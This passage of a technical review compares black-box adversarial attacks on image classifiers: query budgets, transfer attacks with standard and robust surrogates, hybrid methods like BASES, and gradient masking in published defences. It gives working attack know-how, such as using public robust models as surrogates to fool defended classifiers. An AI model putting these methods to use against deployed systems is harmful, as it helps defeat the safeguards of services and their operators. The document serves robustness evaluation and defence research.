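| Boundary Attack (2018) | label | ResNet-50 | Euclidean, no fixed ε | any wrong label | about 1.2 million |
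| NES, label-only version (2018) | label | Inception v3 | maximum, 0.05 | one chosen label | 2.7 million (median) |
| NES (2018) | scores | Inception v3 | maximum, 0.05 | one chosen label | 11,550 (median) |
| RayS (2020) | label | ResNet-50 | maximum, 0.05 | any wrong label | under 1,000 (average) |
| Square Attack | scores | ResNet-50 | maximum, 0.05 | any wrong label | under 500 for most images |

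The label-only version of NES replaces the missing scores with an estimate of how often noisy copies of a picture receive the chosen label. Each estimate takes many queries. The last row comes from the curve by Yatsura and colleagues for an undefended network.

The thousandfold drop in queries in this table overstates how much the algorithms improved, because the attacks had different goals. The Boundary Attack used its 1.2 million queries to make the perturbation as small as possible, continuing long after it had become invisible, whereas RayS stops as soon as the perturbation is within ε. Reaching one chosen label is also much harder than reaching any wrong one. When Andriushchenko and colleagues compared Square Attack with the best earlier maximum-norm attack on several ImageNet networks, with any wrong label as the goal, Square Attack reduced the average number of queries by a factor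 of only 1.8 to 3.

Average query counts also depend on how many queries the experimenter allows before giving up, because they usually leave out failed attacks. With a cap of 500 queries, the attack on the ten invented inputs from the beginning of the report breaks B, C and D, after an average of 163 queries. With a cap of 5,000, the same attack on the same model also breaks E, F and G, and the average rises to 1,315. An average is informative only alongside the success rate and the cap. Zheng and colleagues report success rates together with the average and median number of queries.

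One study compared 29 query-based attacks, using an undefended ResNet-50 on ImageNet for its overview. Between 2017 and 2022, label-only attacks, which see only the model's predicted label, came to succeed more often and with fewer queries. Most score-based attacks from before 2022, which use the model's output scores, improved on one of these measures but not both. The best attacks of both kinds now also use a surrogate model. Among attacks that only query the target, Square Attack was the best score-based random-search method, and RayS was the best label-only one.

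For label-only attacks in the maximum norm that accept any wrong label, random search also clearly beat gradient estimation. In the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues with mostly random signs, a very rough direction was enough to fool an undefended classifier. An attacker can therefore do better by trying many changes that each take few queries than by using many queries to estimate one gradient accurately.

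### How success grows with the query budget

On undefended networks, robust accuracy quickly falls to zero. Yatsura and colleagues' curve for the undefended ResNet-50 flattens only because the attack has already succeeded on every image.

Weaker attacks leave a longer tail of images that are hard to attack. Zheng and colleagues counted a label-only attack as a failure after 10,000 queries, and they found images on which every algorithm either failed or needed a great many queries. Although individual images differed widely, success rates and average query counts barely changed across five random sets of 1,000 images, with one image per class, and the attacks kept their ranking.

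A network's design affects how many queries an attack needs, even without any defence. Zheng and colleagues divided the average number of queries by the success rate and found higher values for two recent designs, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16, than for the older ResNet-50 and VGG-19. This may be because the regions for each label were larger and less fragmented in the recent networks, as pictures of the decision boundaries showed. The measure is crude, because an attack that succeeds half the time with 1,000 queries gets the same value as one that always succeeds with 2,000. The recent designs gave no extra protection against white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the model's weights.

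Adversarially trained networks lose accuracy over a much longer range of queries, and it is hard to say where their curves flatten. In Yatsura and colleagues' results for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 at ε = 4/255, raising the original Square Attack's budget from 500 to 1,000 queries lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, and raising it from 2,500 to 5,000 lowered accuracy by 4.3 points. The loss per thousand extra queries shrank from 5.2 points to 1.7, so the curve appears to level off on a linear axis. But the loss per doubling of the budget grew, so an attacker who can easily double their budget should not expect diminishing returns at this point.

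From 1,000 queries onwards, the learned version of the attack lowered the model's accuracy by about two percentage points with each doubling of queries. If that rate held, accuracy would take more than eight further doublings, or well over a million queries, to fall from 45.8% to 27.6%, the model's robust accuracy in the same table. This is a rough extrapolation, and the attack could stop improving long before then.

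The curve can reach its floor on smaller pictures. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Dong and colleagues, score-based attacks with up to 20,000 queries brought the PGD-trained network within 0.3 points of its white-box result. Judging by those white-box attacks, more queries would have achieved almost nothing further. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, 49 times fewer than the dog photograph, which probably explains much of the difference.

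### A thousand queries against robust ImageNet models

Many papers on black-box attacks tested them only on undefended or weakly defended models. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024; revised February 2026) tested them on models from the RobustBench leaderboard. It used the leaderboard's 5,000 ImageNet validation images and its perturbation limit of ε = 4/255 in the maximum norm, and counted any wrong label as a successful attack.

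Two of their attacks, Square Attack and SignFlip, rely on queries alone. Square Attack uses the model's scores, while SignFlip uses only its predicted labels. SignFlip repeatedly shrinks an adversarial perturbation and then randomly flips the signs of a few of its entries, keeping the changes that leave the image misclassified. Each attack could make at most 1,000 queries per image. The table compares their success rates with AutoAttack's.

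| Model | Parameters | SignFlip | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 12 million | 4.60% | 20.58% | 50.53% |
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 4.29% | 16.05% | 43.84% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 69 million | 3.79% | 15.09% | 42.87% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 million | 1.63% | 8.90% | 28.01% |
| Swin-B | 88 million | 1.28% | 8.71% | 27.14% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 million | 1.42% | 8.56% | 25.95% |
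| Swin-L | 197 million | 1.65% | 8.65% | 25.98% |

The first three networks had standard adversarial training. The other four also had large-scale pre-training, heavy data augmentation and other refinements. Subtracting an attack's success rate from 100% does not give the robust accuracy, because the model also gets some clean pictures wrong. AutoAttack had a success rate of 43.84% on the ResNet-50, whose robust accuracy was 34.96% rather than 56.16%.

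Square Attack succeeded on about a third as many images as AutoAttack, or slightly more, on every model in the table. This supports Djilani and colleagues' view that white-box robustness can serve as a proxy for black-box robustness, at least for ranking models that differ a lot. It is a poor proxy for ranking models that are close in robustness. From ConvNeXt-B to ConvNeXt-L, AutoAttack's success rate drops by two points while Square Attack's drops by a third of a point. Square Attack's rate hardly changes from Swin-B to Swin-L.

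SignFlip, which uses only the model's labels, succeeded a seventh to a quarter as often as Square Attack, which uses its scores. SignFlip has to start far from the original input and use queries to get closer, and 1,000 is not many for that. A service that returns only labels would therefore have looked very robust in this experiment, but only against this attack with this query limit.

The paper's comparison with an undefended ResNet-50 is harder to use. In a highlighted summary, Djilani and colleagues write that adversarial training reduced Square Attack's success rate from 79.04% to 16.06%. The 16.06% is the result at ε = 4/255 (16.05% in their table), which suggests that the 79.04% is too. But in the running text they report that Square Attack reached 79% at ε = 16/255 with twice the queries, and they do not say clearly whether the target was the undefended or the defended model. No table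 in the paper shows which model and ε the 79.04% belongs to.

Other evidence favours ε = 4/255 for the undefended model. Yatsura and colleagues' undefended ResNet-50 had only 8.8% accuracy left after 500 queries at ε = 0.05, which is about 13/255. A similar network would be unlikely to keep its label on a fifth of the images after 2,000 queries at a larger ε. The 79% in the running text might then describe the defended model at ε = 16/255, four times the limit in the main tests. If the undefended model's 79.04% was measured at ε = 4/255, adversarial training cut the success rate of a 1,000-query attack to about a fifth.

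### What the gap to AutoAttack means

If an operator deployed the adversarially trained ResNet-50 and the two success rates held on 10,000 pictures, AutoAttack would find adversarial examples for 4,384 of them. Square Attack, with 1,000 queries per picture, would find them for 1,605 and miss the other 2,779 vulnerable pictures.

The Square Attack result alone understates the model's vulnerability. With more queries, the same attack would probably succeed on some of the 2,779 pictures. AutoAttack includes Square Attack with up to 5,000 queries, so part of the gap may come from the 1,000-query limit in this test rather than from the lack of gradients. A better algorithm, such as Yatsura and colleagues' learned version, would succeed on other pictures, and attackers with a robust surrogate could succeed on still more. The experimenters chose the 1,000-query limit, and an attacker can exceed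 it unless the service enforces it.

Djilani and colleagues argue that a shortage of queries does not explain the low success rates, and call the effect of doubling the query budget negligible. However, their tables show this test only for two hybrid attacks at ε = 16/255, and the success rate of one rose from 32.67% to 37.79% on the ResNet-50. They report no such test of Square Attack at ε = 4/255, where Yatsura and colleagues' curve was still falling at 5,000 queries. Djilani and colleagues also attribute Square Attack's difficulty against the strongest models to differences between the target's decision boundary and the surrogate's, which is doubtful because Square Attack has no surrogate. A simpler explanation seems to be that a robust model has fewer adversarial examples within ε, so random squares are less likely to produce one.

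Reporting only the AutoAttack result would be the opposite mistake for an attacker limited to 1,000 queries per picture. The number of queries that attacker needs per adversarial example rises faster than the success rates suggest, because every failed attempt uses all 1,000. On the ResNet-50, 8,395 failures used 8.4 million queries. The 1,605 successes used up to 1,000 queries each, so the attacker needed between 5,200 and 6,200 queries per adversarial example.

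| Target | Attack | Success rate | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-50 (if 79.04% is for ε = 4/255) | Square Attack | 79.04% | 270–1,270 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Square Attack | 16.05% | 5,200–6,200 |
| Swin-L | Square Attack | 8.65% | 10,600–11,600 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | SignFlip | 4.29% | 22,300–23,300 |
| Swin-L | SignFlip | 1.65% | 59,600–60,600 |

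These figures are for an attacker who treats all pictures alike. Attackers who give up early on difficult pictures, or who cycle through many pictures at once, would need fewer queries per adversarial example. Even so, an adversarial example takes at least about ten times as many queries against Swin-L as against the undefended ResNet-50, a difference that neither success rate shows by itself. Whether this deters attackers depends on what a query costs and what they gain from a wrong label.

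### When "queries" include gradients

*Adversarial Frontiers*, from July 2026, counts each forward pass and each backward pass through the model as a query. A forward pass computes the scores, as an ordinary request does, but a backward pass computes the gradient and requires the weights, so some of these queries are not requests that a service could answer. All the attacks in the study use gradients, so its budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries measure a white-box attacker's computing effort.

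These budgets are not directly comparable with Q, because half of the passes are backward passes, which compute gradients. Each attack in the study runs for up to 500 steps and uses up to 1,000 passes, so an ensemble with 12,000 passes computes about 6,000 gradients. An attacker without the weights would need about 900 million queries to estimate that many gradients for the dog photograph by finite differences.

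The study divides a fixed total of passes among a pool of attacks, each of which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. A greedy algorithm starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly gives more passes to whichever attack would improve the result most per added pass, averaged over 17 models. The study tests the ensembles on another 13 models, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The ensembles use 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes, and each larger one extends the one before it, so adding passes cannot raise the measured robustness.

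Query-based attacks hardly lower robust accuracy for the maximum norm. The table gives robust accuracy at ε = 4/255 for the five ImageNet models in the test group, under the study's own labels.

| Model | AutoAttack | 4,000 passes | 8,000 passes | 12,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3 | 53.9% | 54.1% | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| I6 | 32.2% | 33.7% | 33.6% | 33.1% |
| I8 | 39.1% | 39.9% | 39.8% | 39.6% |
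| I9 | 53.8% | 54.0% | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| I10 | 53.0% | 53.3% | 53.2% | 53.1% |

Tripling the budget changed these results by at most 0.6 points. The curve for attacks with gradients is therefore nearly flat after 4,000 passes, and a model can reasonably be summarised by a single number at a given ε. In Yatsura and colleagues' test at the same ε, doubling the budget of Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, from 2,500 to 5,000 queries lowered the model's accuracy by 4.3 points. Accuracy after a few thousand queries of an attack without gradients therefore depends on the exact query budget.

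Attacks can miss adversarial examples even when the curve is flat. AutoAttack still did slightly better than the 12,000-pass ensemble on all five of these models. In the Euclidean norm, the ensembles beat AutoAttack by an average of 1.5 points on the 13 test models. On I3, at a Euclidean ε of 3.0, robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the largest ensemble. A standard white-box score can therefore overstate robustness, and when it does, the true gap between white-box attacks and a 1,000-query attack is even larger than the measured one.

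*Adversarial Frontiers* also proposes a shortcut for comparing two models. If a new model looks worse after 4,000 passes than an established one does after 12,000, the tester can reject it then, because further passes would only make it look worse. The shortcut also works with true queries, as long as the attack keeps every success it finds. The comparison shows that the new model does worse in this test, but both scores are upper bounds, and an attack from outside the pool might lower the established model's score.

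That caveat matters most for defences that mask their gradients, since all the attacks in the pool could fail against them. The study lists this as a limitation and suggests adding black-box attacks, which would require a broader unit of attack effort than forward and backward passes.

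## Laboratory tests of transfer attacks

An attacker with a good surrogate can do the whole search on their own computer and send the target only the finished picture. For an original picture x with label y, a surrogate f′ and a loss L, Zheng and colleagues write the attack as

$$x^* = x + \underset{\|z\|_p \le \varepsilon}{\arg\max}\; L\big(f'(x+z),\, y\big).$$

The target f does not appear in this formula. The attack can work even when the two models have very different designs, as long as they do the same task. Each success lowers RA(Q) at Q = 1, before a query-based attack has any feedback to use.

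### Keeping the perturbation from fitting one model

PGD is good at maximising the surrogate's loss, but the adversarial examples it produces often fail on the target because the later steps exploit quirks specific to the surrogate. Much of the research on transfer attacks is about preventing this overfitting.

One remedy is momentum. Instead of following the latest gradient, the attack follows a running total of the gradients so far:

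$$g_t = \mu\, g_{t-1} + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_t)\big).$$

The loss is computed on the surrogate, μ sets how much of the old total carries over, α is the step size, and Π_ε clips the image to the perturbation budget. Dividing by the sum of the gradient's absolute values stops a single steep step from dominating the total. If the slopes for one pixel value at four successive steps are +3, +2, −1 and +2, an attack without momentum raises the value twice, lowers it once and raises it again. With μ = 1 the totals are 3, 5, 4 and 6, so the attack raises the value every time. Djilani and colleagues cite success rates above 70% for this attack on undefended models, compared with 30–40% without momentum.

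Another remedy is to change the image before computing the gradient. DI-FGSM randomly resizes and pads the image at about half of the steps, so the attack is less likely to settle on a perturbation that works only at one exact pixel alignment. ADMIX blends in small amounts of other images for the same reason.

The attacker can also vary the surrogate. GHOST randomly rescales the surrogate's skip connections, which carry a layer's input past that layer, to get a slightly different network at each step. LGV trains the surrogate for five more passes over the data at a high learning rate, saves 40 versions along the way, and attacks the whole collection. An ensemble attack adds up the losses of several separately trained models.

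### Standard and robust surrogates

Djilani and colleagues ran these attacks on the same ImageNet pictures and at the same ε = 4/255 they used for Square Attack. They computed each attack twice, once on an ordinary WideResNet-101-2 and once on an adversarially trained network of the same design. The table shows success rates.

| Target | Surrogate | Momentum | DI-FGSM | GHOST | LGV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
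| Undefended ResNet-50 | standard | 51.62% | 65.95% | 49.36% | 87.39% |
| Undefended ResNet-50 | robust | 15.96% | 15.28% | 17.95% | 81.34% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-18 | standard | 0.98% | 1.51% | 1.13% | 2.17% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-18 | robust | 12.44% | 13.83% | 14.15% | 2.78% |
| Swin-L | standard | 0.51% | 0.88% | 0.53% | 1.10% |
| Swin-L | robust | 8.94% | 8.72% | 8.16% | 1.57% |
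| Ensemble of a robust and a standard model | standard | 2.00% | 2.79% | 1.70% | 2.57% |
| Ensemble of a robust and a standard model | robust | 7.59% | 7.07% | 6.69% | 4.90% |

Adversarial training looks like an almost complete defence against transfer attacks that use standard surrogates. Djilani and colleagues highlight a fall in LGV's success rate from 87.39% to 2.17%, but the figures come from targets with different architectures, a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-18. In another of their experiments, both targets were ResNet-50s, and the rate still fell from 90.11% to either 1.33% or 2.92% (their tables disagree).

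Much of that apparent protection came from the choice of surrogate. GHOST succeeded against Swin-L on 0.53% of images with the standard surrogate and 8.16% with the robust one. Across all attacks and defended targets tested, including attacks not in the table, robust surrogates raised the success rate by about 6.5 percentage points, but they lowered it by 35 points on average against the undefended ResNet-50.

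LGV gained almost nothing from the robust surrogate because its extra training made the surrogate vulnerable to attack again. Djilani and colleagues tested ten of the versions saved during that training, and all had a robust accuracy of 0%, while ten GHOST variants of the same network averaged 51.54%. Attacks made with the weakened versions still worked well against the undefended ResNet-50.

The ensemble in the last two rows combines a robust network with a standard one to keep accuracy on clean pictures high. AutoAttack succeeds slightly less often on the ensemble than on Swin-L (25.48% against 25.98%), but attacks from a standard surrogate succeed two to four times as often on the ensemble as on Swin-L. The momentum attack even succeeds slightly more often on the ensemble than on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, although the ensemble's robust accuracy in white-box tests is 58.5% and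 the ResNet-50's is 35%. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the standard network is the cause, since it resembles the surrogates attackers usually choose. This explanation fits the results with a robust surrogate, where the momentum attack, DI-FGSM and GHOST all succeed slightly less often on the ensemble than on Swin-L.

### Why one perturbation fools several models

The most direct explanation for transfer is that models trained for the same task have similar gradients. The more closely the surrogate's gradient aligns with the target's, the more a perturbation built from it raises the target's loss. The gradients need not agree closely, as Ilyas and colleagues' experiment with mostly random signs showed.

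*Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2025) compared the gradients of pairs of undefended CIFAR-10 networks and found a median cosine of about 0.25 with ordinary training settings. For a picture of 3,072 numbers, an attacker who measured slopes along random directions would need about 192 directions, and therefore 193 queries, to get an estimate that good. A surrogate provides such an estimate at every step without querying the target. Djilani and colleagues compared gradients on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and found that the gradients of robust targets were closer to those of robust surrogates than to those of standard ones, even when the architectures were very different.

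Different models may have similar gradients because they share non-robust features, which are patterns too faint for people to notice but that still predict the label in the training data. Two networks that learn from similar data pick up many of the same patterns, so a perturbation that imitates those patterns misleads both. The best-known evidence is a 2019 experiment in which Andrew Ilyas, Shibani Santurkar and others perturbed each training picture towards a different class and gave it that class as its label. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person, but a network trained on these pictures still classified ordinary test pictures far better than chance. Adversarial training discourages reliance on such patterns, which would explain why perturbations from standard surrogates rarely fool robust models.

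A third explanation is the surrogate's smoothness, or how gradually its loss changes with the image. On a jagged loss surface, an attack can reach a peak that no other model shares. LGV was designed to collect smoother surrogates, and its 87.39% success rate against the undefended ResNet-50 supports this explanation. But its failure against robust targets suggests that smoothness helps only if the surrogate has also learned the right features.

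These explanations overlap and are broader than the experiments behind them. Djilani and colleagues list ten theories of transfer and point out that researchers mostly tested them with simple attacks, large perturbations, or models with little or no defence.

### The learning rate pulls in two directions

If similar gradients cause transfer, an operator could try to train a network whose gradients are unusual. Zimmer and Karame did this by lowering the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step. Training at a high rate tends to end in regions where small changes to the weights have little effect, and networks there usually respond smoothly to changes in the picture too. A low rate gives a less smooth network. With lower rates, the median cosine between the network's gradients and those of a normally trained surrogate fell from about 0.25 towards zero.

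They attacked each network in two ways at ε = 8/255. The transfer attack used ten surrogates of various designs, all trained with default settings, and the query-based attack was Square Attack with 500 queries per picture. The results for a single ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 were:

| Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under transfer attack | Accuracy under Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
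| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.1 (default) | 95% | 0% | 26% |

The lowest rate raised accuracy by 48 points against the transfer attack but lowered it by 13 points against the query-based attack and by 12 on clean images. The trade-off was much worse on ImageNet. Lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised accuracy under the transfer attack only from 11% to 20%, while clean accuracy fell from 69% to 47% and accuracy under Square Attack fell from 34% to 12%.

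Zimmer and Karame also offer a theoretical reason, but their formula supports only half of it. They bound the probability that a perturbation fools both models by a sum of two terms, one for each model. The target's term is

$$\frac{\xi}{\mathcal{L}_{\min} - \varepsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{1+S}{2}}\right) - \sigma\varepsilon^2},$$

where ξ is the target's average loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\min}$ the smallest loss it assigns to any wrong label, B the largest length of its gradient, S the largest cosine between the two models' gradients, and σ the sharpest curvature of its loss. They conclude that a less smooth target, with a larger σ, has a lower bound. In the formula, a larger σ makes the denominator smaller and the bound higher.

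Suppose $\mathcal{L}_{\min}$ = 4, εB = 1 and σε² = 0.5. Lowering S from 1 to 0 raises the denominator from 1.50 to 1.79 and cuts the term by 16%. If σ also doubles, the denominator falls to 1.29 and the term is 16% above its original value. The theory therefore supports a low learning rate only if the drop in gradient similarity outweighs the added curvature. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that it does, at least against surrogates trained at the default rate.

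This protection may not last, because an attacker who knows the training procedure can train surrogates at the low rate too. The experiment did not include such an attacker. Training several networks on separate parts of the data and averaging their outputs also made transfer harder. Seven such networks at the default rate kept 63% accuracy under the transfer attack and 41% under Square Attack, with 86% on clean pictures. A single adversarially trained network did better than any of these defenses, with 69% under transfer, 68% under Square Attack and the same clean accuracy, but adversarial training can take up to 40 hours on a graphics processor.

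### BASES: choosing the mixture of surrogates

Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, built a hybrid attack called BASES, which uses the target's answers to search over mixtures of surrogates instead of over pixels. Each of N surrogates f_i has a weight w_i, the weights add up to 1, and every choice of weights gives one perturbed picture:

$$x^*(w) = x + \underset{\|z\|\le\varepsilon}{\arg\max} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, L\big(f_i(x+z), y\big).$$

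1. Give all surrogates equal weight, compute the picture with PGD, and query the target.
2. If the target still gives the correct label, pick one surrogate and compute two new pictures, one with its weight slightly raised and one with it slightly lowered. Rescale the weights each time so that they add up to 1.
3. Query the target with both pictures and keep the weights that bring it closer to an error.
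4. Go on to the next surrogate, and stop as soon as any query succeeds.

With three surrogates, the first picture uses weights of 0.33 each. Raising the first weight by 0.1 and rescaling gives 0.39, 0.30 and 0.30, and lowering it gives 0.26, 0.37 and 0.37. If the target's margin for "dog" is 0.12 on the picture made with the raised weight and 0.35 on the one made with the lowered weight, the attacker keeps 0.39, 0.30 and 0.30.

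BASES searches over only as many dimensions as there are surrogates, 20 in the main experiments, compared with 150,528 for the dog photograph. Cai and colleagues attacked three undefended ImageNet networks at ε = 16/255, aiming for one chosen wrong label. They succeeded on 95.9% of pictures against VGG-19 with an average of 3.0 queries, and on more than 99% against DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-50 with an average of 1.8. The best earlier hybrid attacks needed about 70 to 100 queries and succeeded less often. BASES shifts the work to the attacker's own computer, where preparing one query with 20 surrogates took about 18 seconds on a single graphics card.

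BASES did far worse against defended models. Djilani and colleagues tested it and TREMBA, another hybrid attack, at ε = 4/255, counting any wrong label as a success. TREMBA trains a generator on the surrogates to turn a short list of numbers into a perturbation, then adjusts those numbers using NES and the target's scores.

| Target | Surrogates | BASES | TREMBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-50 | standard | 81.08% | 89.56% |
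| Undefended ResNet-50 | robust | 17.94% | 67.54% |
| Swin-L | standard | 1.26% | 1.25% |
| Swin-L | robust | 12.55% | 4.40% |
| Ensemble of a robust and a standard model | standard | 4.77% | 2.94% |
| Ensemble of a robust and a standard model | robust | 11.77% | 5.33% |

BASES's 12.55% success rate against Swin-L is the highest in these tests for any attack that used surrogates on that model, and about half of AutoAttack's. It may overstate the attack's strength, because one of the robust surrogates was Swin-B, a smaller network of the same type that the same research group had trained with the same defence. BASES would probably succeed less often against a target that had no such similar model among the public ones.

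Unsuitable surrogates can also make queries less useful. Against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, TREMBA with standard surrogates succeeded on 3.56% of images with about 4,000 queries each. Square Attack, which uses no surrogate, succeeded on 16.05% with 1,000 queries each. TREMBA can only submit perturbations that its generator produces, and few of those seem to work on a robust model.

To rule out a shortage of computation, Djilani and colleagues quadrupled both attacks' budgets against this ResNet-50. TREMBA's success rate rose from 3.56% to 5.24% with about 16,000 queries per image. For BASES, they quadrupled the PGD steps on the surrogates, not the queries to the target, and its success rate fell from 2.83% to 2.56%. In another test, at ε = 16/255, they doubled the number of queries against nine defended models. TREMBA gained between 3.8 and 5.7 percentage points on each model, and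 BASES gained at most 0.3. BASES searches quickly over ten weights, but it soon runs out of new perturbations to try.

### Whether the queries help at all

In *TransferBench*, Brau, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared 15 attacks on 11 target models and concluded that refining an attack with the target's answers to queries brings little or no benefit, even on ordinary targets. They report that existing hybrid methods did worse in every scenario than simple baselines, which included attacks without queries and a plain average of the surrogates. This seems hard to reconcile with a method reported to succeed after about three queries.

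The two studies used different surrogates and targets. BASES used 20 surrogates, while most of the competing methods that Brau and colleagues list had originally used three or four. The 20 included VGG-13, VGG-16, DenseNet-161, DenseNet-201 and ResNeXt-101, so each of the three main targets was closely related to some of the surrogates. Cai and colleagues' own success rates were much lower when they used only four surrogates. Brau and colleagues varied how similar the surrogates' architectures were and included robust targets.

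Cai and colleagues also used a different baseline, comparing BASES mainly with other hybrid attacks. This leaves open how well the same 20 surrogates would do with equal weights and no feedback, but their results give part of the answer. When any wrong label counted as a success, the attack took 1.2 queries on average. Successes that didn't come on the first query took at least two, so at least about four in five came on the first query, through transfer alone, before the target had given any feedback.

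Queries did matter when the attack had to produce one chosen label. Against VGG-19, success rose from 54% on the first query to 96% after 50. But each query also tries a different picture, and some of those pictures would have worked without any guidance from earlier answers. Another experiment by Cai and colleagues, on 100 pictures, comes close to testing this. They saved the sequence of pictures that BASES produced while attacking VGG-19 and sent it, in order, to six other models until one picture worked. The answers from those six models did not influence the pictures. Success still reached nearly 100% on five of them. On the sixth, a vision transformer unlike most of the surrogates, it rose from 18% to 63%.

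Both findings can therefore be right. An attacker gains a lot from submitting several varied pictures and perhaps little from adjusting them based on the model's answers. An operator who hides the scores would prevent the adjustments but not the repeated attempts.

Mismatched comparisons are a wider problem in this field. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) put more than 30 transfer attacks into one benchmark to compare them on equal terms, and *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review with its own benchmark, also addresses unfair comparisons. One source of unfairness in Djilani and colleagues' data is computing effort. Against the undefended ResNet-50, DI-FGSM, an attack from 2019, succeeded on 65.95% of pictures with 10 calls to the surrogate per picture. ADMIX, from 2021, used 150 calls and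 reached 64.75%. Researchers who compared a new attack with DI-FGSM without equalising the calls could easily attribute to the attack's design an improvement that came from extra computation.

### Public robust models as surrogates

The results with robust surrogates show that a good transfer test result can become outdated when someone publishes a new model. If an operator had deployed Swin-L and tested it with the momentum attack on a standard surrogate, the attack would have succeeded on 0.51% of pictures. Once a robust WideResNet-101-2 is published, an attacker can use it as the surrogate, and the same attack on the same deployed model succeeds on 8.94%. RobustBench distributes such models so that researchers can check each other's claims, but attackers can download them too. Djilani and colleagues found that none of the developers of the 20 highest-ranked ImageNet defences on the RobustBench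 leaderboard had examined whether their model might strengthen black-box attacks.

With a transfer attack that succeeds 8.94% of the time, an attacker who doesn't care which picture is misclassified needs about 11 queries per adversarial example. Square Attack needed more than 10,000 queries against the same model for about the same overall success rate. A limit of 1,000 queries per picture would not hinder the transfer attack. An attacker who wants one particular picture misclassified is much worse off, since a single attempt fails about 91% of the time.

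The attacker also doesn't need to know whether the target is robust. They can compute one picture on a standard surrogate and another on a robust one, and submit both. This takes one extra query and guarantees at least the better of the two success rates in the table.

Transfer attacks on undefended models have improved in the same way. Dong and colleagues' undefended CIFAR-10 network kept 70.3% accuracy under the transfer attacks of 2019. Zimmer and Karame's undefended network kept 0% at the same ε against a newer attack using ten surrogates, though the comparison is rough because the networks differ. The algorithms are still improving. In *Consensus-Robust Transfer Attacks via Parameter and Representation Perturbations*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) claim a success rate 19.1 points above the best earlier method with a single surrogate, in tests on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

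New surrogates do not make white-box results outdated in this way, because a white-box attack already uses the target itself as the surrogate. AutoAttack's 25.98% on Swin-L is therefore a better figure for planning than any transfer result, even for an operator who keeps the weights secret.

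## Published defences re-tested over the years

AutoAttack's figure for Swin-L is useful for planning only because the attack works properly on that model. For many defences, other researchers attacked the same models again and found that the published white-box figures were far too high. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that most papers proposing defences "are quickly shown to be incorrect". The time this takes and the kind of attack used matter to an operator deciding how far to trust a new defence.

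### A flat loss close to the boundary

When a reported robustness figure is too high, the usual cause is gradient masking, which can be illustrated with an input that is a single number. Suppose the original input is x = 0, the attacker may move it by up to ε = 4, and the model mislabels it once x reaches 3. The loss rises in steps. It is 0.1 for x below 1, 0.4 from 1 to 2, 0.6 from 2 to 3, and 1.2 from 3 upwards.

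Every x from 3 to 4 is an adversarial example, but PGD starts at x = 0, where the slope of the loss is zero. So it stays there, and after 1,000 steps the tester records that the model resisted the attack.

Attackers who don't use the target's gradient have little trouble:

- A score-based attacker queries x = 2 and x = −2, reads losses of 0.6 and 0.1, and moves to the right. (With queries at 0.5 and −0.5 they would read 0.1 twice and learn nothing, so the step has to be wider than the plateau.)
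- A decision-based attacker starts from a wrong answer at x = 10 and halves the distance. The label is wrong at 5, right at 2.5 and wrong at 3.75, which is within ε.
- A transfer attacker runs PGD on a surrogate whose loss rises smoothly, ends up at x = 4, and succeeds with one query.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner identified three ways a defence's design can cause this, and textbooks such as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) repeat their list. Rounding or unstable arithmetic can shatter the gradient, as in the staircase. Randomness in the model makes the gradient change each time it is computed. A defence that runs a network many times in a loop can make the gradient vanish or explode.

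A network can also develop masking during training, without any such component. In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples from a one-step attack that started from large random noise. PGD reduced its accuracy to 0%. They then added label smoothing, which trains the network to make less confident predictions. At their strongest setting, the target for the correct class was 25% instead of 100%. Accuracy under the same PGD attack rose to about 75%, because the loss had become flat around each image. Most of the effect disappeared when they trained on a ten-step attack instead.

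*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) reports on a network trained against a one-step attack at ε = 16/255. Oddly, the network classified more of the attacked images correctly (88.5%) than the clean ones (71%). PGD reduced its accuracy to 0%, and a query-based attack reduced it to 1%.

Gradient masking can come from a feature unrelated to robustness. In *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021) studied a training method that adds noise to protect the privacy of people in the training data. On one small digit classifier trained with heavy noise, PGD's success rate stopped rising after about ten steps and never reached 100%. Earlier researchers had taken this plateau as a sign that privacy training also makes models robust.

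### The 2018 re-tests

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined the nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, with unproven claims of white-box robustness. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. One of the six was a method for detecting adversarial examples that its developers had not meant as a defence. The remaining two defences withstood the attacks. Adversarial training kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031, or about 8/255. The other defence's reported accuracy was only about 15%, at half that ε.

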